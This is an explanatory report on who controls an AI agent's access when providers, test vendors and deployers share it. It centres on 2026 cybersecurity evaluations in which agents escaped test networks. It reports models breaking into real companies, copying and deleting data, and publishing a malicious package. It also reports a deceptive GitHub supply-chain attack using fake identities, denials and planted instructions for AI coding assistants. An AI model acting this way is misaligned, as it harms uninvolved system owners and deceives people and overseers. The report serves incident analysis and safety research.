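# Who decides what an AI agent may access when one party supplies the model and another supplies the tools

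## The parties and the layers of control that set an agent's access

In 2026 Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, tested several of them in hacking exercises. The models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but the machines they used did have it. The security-testing firm Irregular had built the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and reports that the models went on to break into the systems of three outside organisations.

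An AI agent is a model that software runs in a loop, turning the model's output into actions on other computer systems. Several organisations usually share control over which systems the agent can access. One company trains the model, another may supply the network connection and passwords, and others own the systems the agent acts on. This division of control occurs both in safety tests by outside organisations and in ordinary business use.

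### From a model's output to an action

A language model takes in text and produces text. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use. Such a model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. Engineers call the software that makes this possible a harness. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), the harness includes the loop that repeats these steps, the tools, the guardrails, and the management of what the model gets to read.

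When a company asks its agent to look up an unpaid invoice, the harness sends the model the instructions, the task and a description of each available tool, all as text. The model replies with text that names a tool and the values to pass to it, in this case a search tool for the accounting system and the invoice number. The accounting system has received nothing at this point. The harness reads the reply, checks it against any rules its operator has written, may ask a person to approve it, and runs the tool. The tool connects to the accounting system and presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that the system accepts as proof of permission. The accounting system returns the record or refuses. The harness adds this response to the earlier text and sends all of it back to the model, which has no other record of the exchange, and the process repeats.

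Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, splits the cycle into similar steps. The model only recommends an action, the harness decides whether to carry it out, and the outside system decides whether to comply. Burgess argues that whoever stands behind each component is therefore responsible for what that component accepted. The paper is short and theoretical, with no case studies. It describes the mechanism correctly, but in practice the harness can exercise almost no choice. A harness for hacking tests will often give the model a command line and execute whatever commands it returns. Anthropic's later assessment of the 2026 incidents describes runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours in which the models alternated between reasoning and tool calls with no human turn.

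### The parties

The model provider is the company that trains the model and serves it to others, usually over an API, which lets other organisations' software send requests to the provider's servers. The tool-granting party gives the agent its tools, credentials or network connection. In a safety test, this is often an evaluator, an outside organisation that tests the model or builds the test environment. In everyday business, it is a deployer, an organisation that uses an agent in its own work.

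The user sets the agent its task and may also grant it tools. In Anthropic's own applications, for example, users choose which tools to enable and can mark an action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. The system owner runs a system that the agent might reach, and has the right to allow or refuse access. System owners may not know that the agent exists. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had detected the intrusion.

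### The layers

Seven settings determine what an agent will try to do and what it can do. The first is in the model, and the last is in the system the agent is trying to access.

The first layer of control is the model's training. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes safeguards that developers train into a model from the filters and monitoring they add when the model is deployed, and describes layering them because each one sometimes fails. A trained tendency to refuse stays with the model in every setting, although a provider can also test a version without it. The models in Irregular's environment had kept their safety training.

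They no longer had the next layer, the cyber classifiers, which are provider-side filters that detect and block use of the model for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its classifiers run over the model's inputs and outputs in real time. A provider that serves its model over an API can therefore filter requests wherever the tools run. Providers lift the filters for some tests to measure what the underlying model can do.

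The prompt sets out the task and may also state its scope (the systems the agent may act on), but it enforces nothing. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase a limit as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a claim ("You do not have internet access"). A claim can turn out to be false, which leaves the model with no rule to follow.

The tool list determines which kinds of action the harness will perform. A tool that can only search invoices limits the agent tightly, while a command line limits it very little because it exposes every program on the machine. Credentials determine which locked systems the agent can use. In a business, a user or administrator usually delegates them to the agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that nobody can steal a credential from an agent's environment if it never enters that environment. Agents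 can also pick up credentials that nobody granted them. In one of the 2026 runs, according to the vendor's account in Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a model obtained credentials that were publicly visible on a website.

Whoever runs the machine controls its network connection and can block all traffic except to destinations on an allowlist. The last layer is the outside system's own login, which belongs to the system owner and varies widely in strength. The openings the Claude models used included weak passwords and pages with no login.

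Anthropic, describing its own products, says that training, classifiers and prompts shape only what an agent tends to do, whereas controls on its environment limit what it can do. When an agent has an open network connection, for example, a harmful attempt is possible, and a badly worded prompt makes it more likely.

Control over the seven layers falls differently in four common arrangements:

| Layer | Provider's in-house test | Provider's test in a vendor's environment | Evaluator's test over an API | Business deployment |
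|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Classifiers | Provider, often off for hacking tests | Provider, often off for hacking tests | Provider allows a reduction; evaluator may apply it | Provider, normally on |
| Prompt | Provider | Provider and vendor | Evaluator | Deployer and user |
| Tool list | Provider | Whichever of the two runs the harness | Evaluator | Deployer, sometimes user |
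| Credentials | Provider | Vendor | Evaluator | Deployer and user |
| Network connection | Provider | Vendor | Evaluator | Deployer, or provider if it hosts the product |
| Outside system's login | System owner | System owner | System owner | System owner |

Real cases are less clear-cut than the table, particularly when a provider and a vendor build a test together. Anthropic calls the prompt used in the 2026 exercises "our evaluation prompt", while Irregular describes instructions that included addresses inside its own network.

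In an in-house test, one organisation controls all access up to the login of an outside service. For example, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 its models escaped a test environment the company ran and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

In a vendor's environment, the provider controls the layers that shape the model's behaviour, and the vendor controls those that confine it. The news outlet Semafor, citing OpenAI and Anthropic, reported that in the 2026 case the AI companies had deliberately switched safeguards off and Irregular had left the internet connection open. Irregular also says the internet access was unintentional. Each setting can be defended on its own. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet, and Anthropic says that running without safeguards is safe "only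 if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The problem arose because both settings were in place at once, and neither company knew this.

Business deployments normally keep the provider's classifiers on, which provide a backup if the deployer makes a mistake. Anthropic does not treat this backup as a guarantee, and it asks customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they give an agent and the environments they let it operate in.

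### Reachable and authorised

A system may be reachable by an agent without being authorised for it. The system is reachable if a network path to it exists and it accepts an action the agent can take without a credential, or with one the agent holds or can find. It is authorised only if the task's scope and the system's owner both allow the agent to act on it.

A system "accepts" an action here if it carries the action out, whatever its owner wanted. A website that returns its database in response to a malicious query has accepted the action. An agent's reach therefore depends on the model's skill and persistence as well as on settings, and a stronger model on the same machine with the same tools can reach more. Nobody could have listed in advance the systems that one of the models in the 2026 incidents could reach. It scanned about 9,000 targets before it found an application it could break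 into, partly by reading credentials from an exposed debugging page.

Authorisation requires permission from both the tester and the system's owner because neither can give it on the other's behalf. A tester cannot consent to an attack on someone else's server, and an owner who invites break-in attempts does not expand the agent's assigned task by doing so. Permission is also limited to particular actions. The owner of a public website allows visitors to read its pages, but that permission does not cover copying its customer records.

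An evaluator can deliberately let agents reach far more systems than it authorises them to attack. In a July 2026 test described by OpenAI (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute gave agents live internet access so they could download tools, but authorised attacks only on specified simulated networks.

Agents can also treat being able to reach a system as permission to access it. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models in Irregular's environment, recognised in its written reasoning that its target was a real company. According to Anthropic, it still assumed the company was in scope because the company was reachable from the exercise network and shared a name with the fictional target. The prompt had not defined a scope that would have ruled this out. When Anthropic reran parts of the record with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often.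 This suggests that information about permission can help even when the network allows access it should not, though the model still attacked in some reruns.

The two tests can give different results, as an invented case shows. A vendor builds a capture-the-flag test, in which the agent must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt lists a simulated payroll server and its backup as targets and excludes the vendor's scoring server. The provider has turned off its classifiers, and the vendor has left the internet connection open by mistake.

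| System | Can the agent reach it? | Does the scope allow it? | Does the owner allow it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated payroll server | Yes, through a planted weakness | Yes | Yes | Reachable and authorised |
| Simulated backup server | No, it is offline | Yes | Yes | Authorised, not reachable |
| Vendor's scoring server | Yes, it has no login | No | No | Reachable, not authorised |
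| Real company's website | Yes, its password is easy to guess | Prompt is silent | No | Reachable, not authorised |
| Stranger's cloud account | Yes, with a key left on a public page | Prompt is silent | No | Reachable, not authorised |

The accountability gap concerns the scoring server, the website and the cloud account, which the agent can reach but is not authorised to access. Closing the internet connection would put the website and the cloud account out of reach but leave the scoring server exposed. The stranger could protect the cloud account by revoking the key, without any change on the agent's side. A fuller prompt would not change what the agent can reach, although it might make the agent less likely to attempt access.

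Turning the classifiers back on would help protect the website, but it would probably also stop the attack on the payroll server, which the exercise is meant to measure. Irregular reports that most classifiers flag the legitimate offensive actions in its tests along with the illegitimate ones. A provider that wants the measurement therefore has to leave the classifiers off, and protecting the website then depends heavily on the vendor's network settings.

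The offline backup server could pose a risk even though the agent cannot reach it. An agent that cannot reach an authorised system may turn to unauthorised ones that it can reach. In two of the incidents in Anthropic's July report, the model had trouble reaching its intended target and turned to real systems instead.

No one clearly decided that the agent could attack the real company's website. The vendor unknowingly left the path to the internet open. The provider removed its filters believing that the path was closed, and the company that was attacked had chosen a weak password without considering AI agents. By Burgess's reasoning, the operator of the harness is responsible for the attack, because the harness could have blocked the command. But an operator who believes that every address on the network is simulated has no reason to block it, and in the 2026 tests both the vendor and the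 provider believed that the agent could not reach the internet.

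## Tests whose isolation one party assumed and another configured

Irregular, the vendor whose test network turned out to be open, is a Tel Aviv company of about 35 people. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023, and it is one of the few firms specialising in advanced security tests of AI models, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, a Romanian report relaying CNBC. Several competing model providers hire it, and by November 2026 four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google) had confirmed that their models got into outside organisations' systems during its tests.

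### How the tests were put together

Irregular gives a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, during which it runs thousands of simulations on the model due for release, a baseline model, and often others. It changes the parameters between experiments to cover a range of threats. A scenario can therefore run many times, for several customers and under different settings.

*Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a write-up of an earlier job for Meta, describes two of Irregular's test suites. Atomic Tasks covers separate areas such as network security, and CyScenarioBench consists of multi-stage operations built around a scenario. Irregular says the tests that went wrong were among its most sophisticated, the ones that measure whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. That sounds like CyScenarioBench, although Irregular's August postmortem does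 not name the suite.

In one scenario that the postmortem describes in detail, the model has to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data in a production database (one that a live service depends on) while trying to avoid detection. Irregular's engineers made up the company and chose its name. They usually check such names against existing companies and websites.

For the Claude tests, Irregular supplied the scenario, the target machines and the network around them. Anthropic supplied the unfiltered model and, by its own account, the prompt. Anthropic also seems to have run the harness in at least one case, because in its September reassessment it attributes a fault in that case to "our evaluation harness". If so, Anthropic's software passed the model's commands to Irregular's machines.

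### Where the isolation failed

Anthropic told the models that they were offline when they were not, and it has explained the mismatch in two slightly different ways. In its July report, Anthropic refers to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which suggests that the companies understood their agreement differently. It also refers to a "misconfiguration", which suggests that they had agreed on a sealed network and somebody set it up wrongly.

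Irregular's postmortem is consistent with both a setup mistake and a misunderstanding between the companies. It calls the internet access unintentional, but the first lesson it lists is that Irregular and its customers need a clearer way to document and agree on each test's setup and assumptions. In November, Lahav, the chief executive, told Bloomberg that the tests had run without configured isolation controls and that Irregular corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). He also cited time pressure. His account points to a setup mistake, but a misunderstanding may have come before it, because nobody has published what the companies agreed about the network.

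Neither company noticed the open connection until July. Anthropic says that live monitoring, and validating every internet path before the runs, would have helped expose it sooner. In August it added that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had spent the spring hardening its own systems and had set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, but it says this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

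A quick check would not have found every path to the internet. Opus 4.7's container (a self-contained software environment) had a direct connection, which one attempt to load a public web page would have revealed. Mythos 5 got out with credentials it found inside the exercise. The internal research model had to go through its target machines, which had their own connection. In September Anthropic reported that an early version of Opus 4.6 had found this same exit in January. The earliest cases in the July report date from April, so the exit was either open for months or opened more than once.

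### What Anthropic's models did outside

The July report covers three incidents and six runs, four of which attacked the same company.

In those four runs, Irregular asked Opus 4.7 to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then searched more widely for anything belonging to the fictional company and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It copied user email addresses, read chat histories and deleted an account, and lost access only when the site stopped responding. Anthropic says the incident involved several hundred rows of production data and calls the impact the most serious in its July report.

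In all four runs, the model recognised at some point that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Anthropic later paused copies of the transcript at various points and questioned the model. In 75% of its answers, the model said it was authorised. When the researchers then asked who had authorised it and whether the authorisation covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not.

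Anthropic's reruns with added clues began where the model discovered the real company, and gave these results:

| Added to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | About 67% |
| A banner on the site forbidding access | About 23%, nearly all of it reading only |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

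More proof that the company existed made almost no difference to what the model did.

In the package incident, a document inside the exercise told a fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name. To do this, it had to obtain a real email account, and in the process it looked for a phone number and money to pay for one. The package was public for less than an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that vendor's live database.

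Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, and when security scanners began to install the package, it described them as scripted characters. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly said so about roughly 1% of it during the run.

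The reruns of this case are harder to explain as an honest mistake. Just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to the plan, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of reruns.

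The internal research model lost its target when Irregular's environment shut the machine down after 24 hours, as configured, while the model was still working. The model tested whether the internet it could see was real and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed replica. While scanning about 9,000 targets, it mistook the machines near its old one for other competitors' exercises. Anthropic first wrote that the model got into several neighbouring systems and later corrected this to one. When the model recognised the name of a real company, it declared the company out of scope and stopped.

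In July Anthropic took this as tentative evidence that newer models behave better. Its September experiments weaken that reading, because the model stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point. The model did much better when its instructions let it end a broken task without penalty. In those reruns, which started when the target disappeared, it gave up within four turns every time.

### The further incident disclosed in September

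The additional case happened in the same outside environment and brings the total to seven runs. Anthropic says the early version of Opus 4.6 was working on a different challenge from the same partner in January 2026. SecurityWeek also describes the case as a break-in during a cybersecurity evaluation.

In this test, the model disabled its target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It recognised that the task had become impossible and used a command meant to end the run, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times. It then looked for other ways to the flag, left the test environment through the open exit and broke into a third party's machine, where it gained administrator access, changed settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its text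 allowance.

In its written reasoning, the model treated the machines as part of the exercise 87% of the time and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone unrelated about 1% of the time. Anthropic is less worried about this model than about the others, mostly because it tried to quit. That attempt also makes blame harder to divide. Irregular controlled the open network, but the model first tried to quit through an option that Anthropic controlled, and that option was unavailable.

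### OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI's August statement describes a sequence much like the Opus 4.7 case. Its models had also been told, falsely, that they were offline, and the fictional target's name again matched a real domain. A model broke into the real website through a basic weakness, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data but had not finished its audit.

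OpenAI does not name the model. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in Irregular's tests, but OpenAI's statement mentions that model only when discussing the AI Security Institute's separate test. CyberScoop also says Mythos confused the two domains, while Anthropic attributes the confusion to Opus 4.7.

In Meta's first public statement, a spokesperson told CNN that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had inadvertently given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model exploited a security vulnerability in another company. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the statement. Meta did not say which model, as SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) points out. Mann's *A Meta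 AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing people familiar with the matter, identified it as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the hacked company's internal systems. In a later, slightly narrower account, which EconoTimes summarises, Meta said that a prerelease version of Muse Spark 1.1 accessed information and changed a website's database during an evaluation in early July.

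As Meta words it, the error was Irregular's alone. Anthropic says that both companies could have prevented its incidents, but that it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. A letter from the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) repeats the account of Irregular's misconfiguration but also questions Meta's own safeguards, including how Meta governs the decision to reduce a model's guardrails for a test. If Meta's arrangement resembled the others, Irregular had no say in that decision.

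Google's case became public last. A later post by Willison (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that Google had confirmed break-ins by a Gemini model at three companies during a test Irregular ran in May. Google's confirmation is known only through the newspaper, and the case is described in much less detail than the Claude cases.

Adding these figures together would not give a reliable number of victims, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models probably broke into the same company. Irregular says that different models from several customers attacked the same real domain. Opus 4.7 found user accounts there with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind.

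### Where Anthropic's and Irregular's accounts differ

Irregular published its postmortem in August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had made their cases public. It deals mainly with the matching domain name and differs on several points from what Anthropic has published.

| Point | Anthropic | Irregular | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios involved | A different one in each incident | A single evaluation scenario | Not as written |
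| Directions to the model | No limit on where to look for the flag | Target's name and internal addresses | Yes |
| What the models took the targets for | Opus 4.7 recognised a real company; others wrote of a simulation or of exercise machines | Mainly part of a simulation | Only in part |
| Frequency | Six runs among about 141,000 in the first review | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations | Perhaps, but the totals measure different things |

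The disagreement about the models' instructions is the easiest to resolve, because giving a model a target's address does not forbid it to go anywhere else. Anthropic says that each model received a target machine. Irregular stresses that the models attacked the real domain "despite receiving no such instructions", while Anthropic emphasizes that they had no instruction against it. An employee would usually understand that an assignment to test one server does not cover a stranger's server, but these models were in an open-ended exercise that rewarded them for finding unexpected routes.

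The accounts conflict on the number of scenarios. Irregular says that later disclosures refer to "the same underlying issue" as Anthropic's July report, that this issue came from one scenario, and that the cases are "not materially separate incidents". An open network could well be the common cause. But the package incident and the internal research model's search among its target's neighbours did not depend on a matching company name, and Anthropic's January case came from a different challenge. Irregular's claim of a single scenario holds only if "scenario" means the whole test environment, but the postmortem uses the word differently when it describes the malicious employee.

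Google's confirmation adds to the difficulty because one unlucky name does not easily explain three separate companies, although Irregular does mention a model that strayed from the matching domain to another site with a similar name. Irregular also says in the postmortem that it waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" before publishing, but Google had not commented by then. Either Irregular did not yet know about the Gemini test in May, or it did not count Google as relevant.

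Both companies' frequency figures are accurate as far as outsiders can tell, but not very informative. Anthropic's total includes every run in which its first review considered internet access possible, whoever built the environment. Irregular's total includes its advanced simulations. The number of runs in which the connection was open and the assigned task had stalled would be more useful, because the model had failed at or lost its intended target in three of Anthropic's four incidents. Neither company has given that number, and the rate of break-ins under those conditions could be far higher than 1 in 10,000.

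### Irregular's postmortem and its critics

Security specialists criticized the postmortem. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who found "a lot of marketing spin in there", and Zack Korman, the head of an AI security company, who called it "full of excuses". Irregular had complained that existing tools are poor at monitoring test logs, and Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec said this seemed like a problem to solve before selling the service.

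Woodward argues that Irregular contradicts itself by calling the cases one issue while also describing internet access as related to "many different" incidents at several organisations. But that description may refer to the wider run of incidents in 2026, including OpenAI's escape into Hugging Face, which would resolve the contradiction. Anthropic's list of separate scenarios is much better evidence for his point than Irregular's wording.

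Woodward also says that Irregular gives three explanations for the matching name and that only one can be the operative cause. Irregular attributes the match to human oversight, says that the domain was too obscure for the initial review to catch, and recommends repeated checks because people keep registering new domains. The first two explanations can easily both be true, though. Woodward is right that repeated checks would help only if the real domain appeared after Irregular had designed the test, and Irregular does not say whether it did.

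His complaint that an outside reader cannot test anything in the postmortem is harder to answer. The postmortem contains no count of incidents, no timeline, and no criteria for judging whether the promised improvements have worked. Irregular had already declined to give a count. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked the company in early August whether other clients had the same problem. A spokesperson called the known cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and would not give further details. Google later confirmed that another client had been affected.

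The published postmortem says that Irregular's affected third parties had received notice, although it gives no names or dates. The Record reports that the postmortem did not say whether they had, so the criticism goes too far on this point.

None of this shows that Irregular meant to mislead anyone. An unfinished audit and confidentiality agreements with customers would also produce a vague document. But a reader who relied on the postmortem alone would wrongly believe that there had been only one scenario and one unlucky name.

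### A failure of operations or of the models

Irregular also concludes that the matching-name case reveals nothing notable about the "capabilities or behavior" of any model, because most frontier models could have broken into the real site, which lacked several common security practices. The claim about capabilities is well supported, since the openings that Anthropic and OpenAI describe were basic. But how easy a site is to break into has no bearing on whether a model should try, and the rerun with an operator's note shows that Opus 4.7 could have behaved the opposite way on the same site.

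Anthropic has changed its assessment of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developers intend. It argued that the models had received false information and had acted on it more or less reasonably. By the end of August it was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. In September it said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

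The two alignment problems are biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it risks harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also built simulated versions of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%, and Sonnet 5 in 12%. These rates probably overestimate how often the models would ordinarily do this, because an automated tester was trying to provoke them. The models were also correct when they concluded that the environments were fake. Still, the models differed widely on tests of the same design, and no network setting explains the differences.

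A decision Anthropic made in training may partly explain the model's behaviour. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with some early exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked, and another version without them. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake and thinks this probably contributed to the behaviour. Irregular could not have known about the decision or corrected for it.

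Some outside specialists object to this line of explanation. Woodward and Rogoyski, in *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, say that phrases such as "motivated reasoning" and "willing" attribute intent to software and could mislead or alarm people. That is a fair complaint about the vocabulary, but the main results do not depend on it. Evidence that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote but barely changed its actions. StartupCafe cites specialists who think the episodes have been exaggerated because the models had orders to find and exploit weaknesses. Those orders explain why the models were attacking something, but they do less to explain why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had identified as real.

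Anthropic's September account deserves more weight than its July one because it draws on experiments as well as the transcripts, and its findings are unfavourable to Anthropic's own products. It is still a company's assessment of itself, and language models did much of the grading. Anthropic has engaged METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate.

Both failures were real, but the open network mattered more. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed, and nothing in the other companies' statements suggests otherwise. The effect of a better prompt is less clear. In July Anthropic thought that clear limits on scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. The September experiments support this for Opus 4.7 but are discouraging for Mythos 5. A reminder of the task's scope made Mythos 5 stop in 90%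 of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Those reruns began when the attack was already under way, so a rule in place from the start might work better, but it would have had to hold for nearly 1,900 actions. If it had failed, the only other barrier would have been network isolation, which Irregular had not put in place.

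## Tests in which the evaluator opened the internet and the provider's filters were off

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, describes hacking exercises that the institute ran in July 2026. AISI chose to give the agents live internet access and to run them with the providers' cyber classifiers off. Between 25 and 28 July, some of the agents used the access they had been given to deceive real people and to try to get malicious code into a real software project. Irregular's tests had combined the same two conditions without either company knowing.

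### Two permissions

AISI wanted to compare a new cyber range (a simulated network built for security exercises) with one it already had. Seven models made 122 attempts on the two ranges. Each agent ran in a virtual machine (a computer imitated in software) that separated it from AISI's other systems, and AISI saw no agent try to break through this separation. It protected only AISI, because there was no comparable barrier between the agents and the internet.

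AISI says it gave the agents internet access because they needed to download tools and because a capable human attacker would be online too. It switched off the classifiers for the usual reason, to measure the underlying model. With the classifiers on, a low score could mean that the model is bad at hacking or that a classifier blocked it. The difference matters because people sometimes find ways around classifiers.

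The network was AISI's own, so AISI could open it. The classifiers belong to the providers, but AISI says it can disable them as a "trusted testing partner". That sounds like a standing permission rather than one the provider grants for each test, although neither AISI's nor OpenAI's account of the incident gives the terms.

If the evaluator opens the internet or the provider turns off its filters, but not both, the other party's strong control stays in place. In these tests both happened, so only the agents' training and the wording of the prompt restrained them.

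### What the agents did

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a code-hosting site, for words related to the exercise and found a public project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the task. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker corrupts software that the target will later install.

The agent proposed a project change that contained malicious code and spent many hours trying to get it approved. It invented several identities, using one to pose as an independent reviewer and others to write to the project's two maintainers. It also hid instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read them.

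When somebody warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. *Incident Report*, a blog post about AISI's technical paper (Willison, 2026), reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning at this point. The agent planned to post a supporting comment a few minutes after its denial so that the comment would look independent. According to AISI, the agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

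A human maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says several attempts came close to succeeding and that people's vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, stopped them.

GPT-5.6 Sol did much less. OpenAI reports that the model reused a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public, tried to get around limits on accounts and requests, and registered with outside network services. It also exposed a server on its test machine to the internet, hosting attack code intended for the range. The setup did not work, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

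It is unclear how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and AISI calls its own evidence mixed. The agent planned a comment to look independent, which shows that it expected a reader who could be fooled, but it may have thought that reader was scripted.

### What the numbers can support

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. It attributes two to a single GPT-5.6 Sol run and the other 17 to Mythos 5, so the other nine runs were all Mythos 5 runs and the remaining five models took no unsanctioned actions.

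| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | About 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | About 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | About 8% | 19 |

These shares describe what happened over four days in July and are poor estimates of how often either model would behave this way elsewhere. The samples are small. Even if every run had been independent, 9 in 43 would be compatible with an underlying rate from about 11% to 35%, and 1 in 35 with a rate from under 1% to about 14%.

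The runs were not independent, either. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts. The token that GPT-5.6 Sol picked up also came from another agent. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent, so some of the nine runs might have stayed within bounds if that agent had left nothing behind.

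The conditions were also unusual because the task was very hard, AISI misconfigured the prompt in some runs, and neither model is sold in the configuration AISI tested.

Still, the AISI figures help show how often runs go wrong when the agent has a working internet connection, which Irregular's tests did not establish. Every run in AISI's exercise had one, and about one in twelve went wrong. A very low rate across all tests is therefore weak evidence of how agents behave once they are online and stuck.

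### How AISI wrote the scope

According to OpenAI, the agents' instructions were to act as security experts in a capture-the-flag exercise, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but it did not explain how the agents could and could not use the internet. AISI meant the connection for downloading tools but never told the agents this.

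On an ordinary reading, the list of permitted targets ruled out the GitHub project as a target. The prompt was less clear about what the agents could do to reach a permitted target. They were still trying to get into the range, and they used outside people and services as a way in. A list of targets doesn't settle whether an agent may open an account, write to a stranger or publish code along the way.

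Even a more generous reading of the prompt would not have authorised these actions, because they also needed permission from the owners of the outside systems. GitHub allows anyone to open an account and propose a change to a public project, but only under its terms of service, and it confirmed to AISI that some of the agents' activity violated them. The maintainers' invitation to contribute to their software did not cover malware.

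AISI and OpenAI agree on the main facts but stress different ones:

| Point | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the prompt | Agents had no specific instruction against using the open internet or deceiving people | Prompt named systems in and out of scope but left internet use unexplained |
| Whether the task was solvable within scope | Some prompts wrongly led agents to believe it was not | The unsanctioned actions were not required to complete the task |
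| Who switched off the classifiers | AISI, as a trusted partner with the ability to do so | AISI |

The accounts of whether the task could be solved are compatible, because a permitted route existed but some agents had reason to think that it did not. However, someone who read only OpenAI's statement would not know that a faulty prompt had pushed some agents towards leaving the scope. The statement also mentions the disabled classifiers without describing OpenAI's part in allowing this. AISI could not have switched off a filter on a provider's servers unless the provider had made that possible.

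### Whether anyone assessed the combination

Neither AISI nor OpenAI describes anyone assessing open internet access and disabled filters together for Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It does not say whether it had considered the disabled filters at the same time.

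AISI lists several other contributing causes. The agents persisted with a difficult goal and kept looking for routes their operators had not intended. The misconfigured prompts made the task look impossible, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went outside the scope even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation live. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

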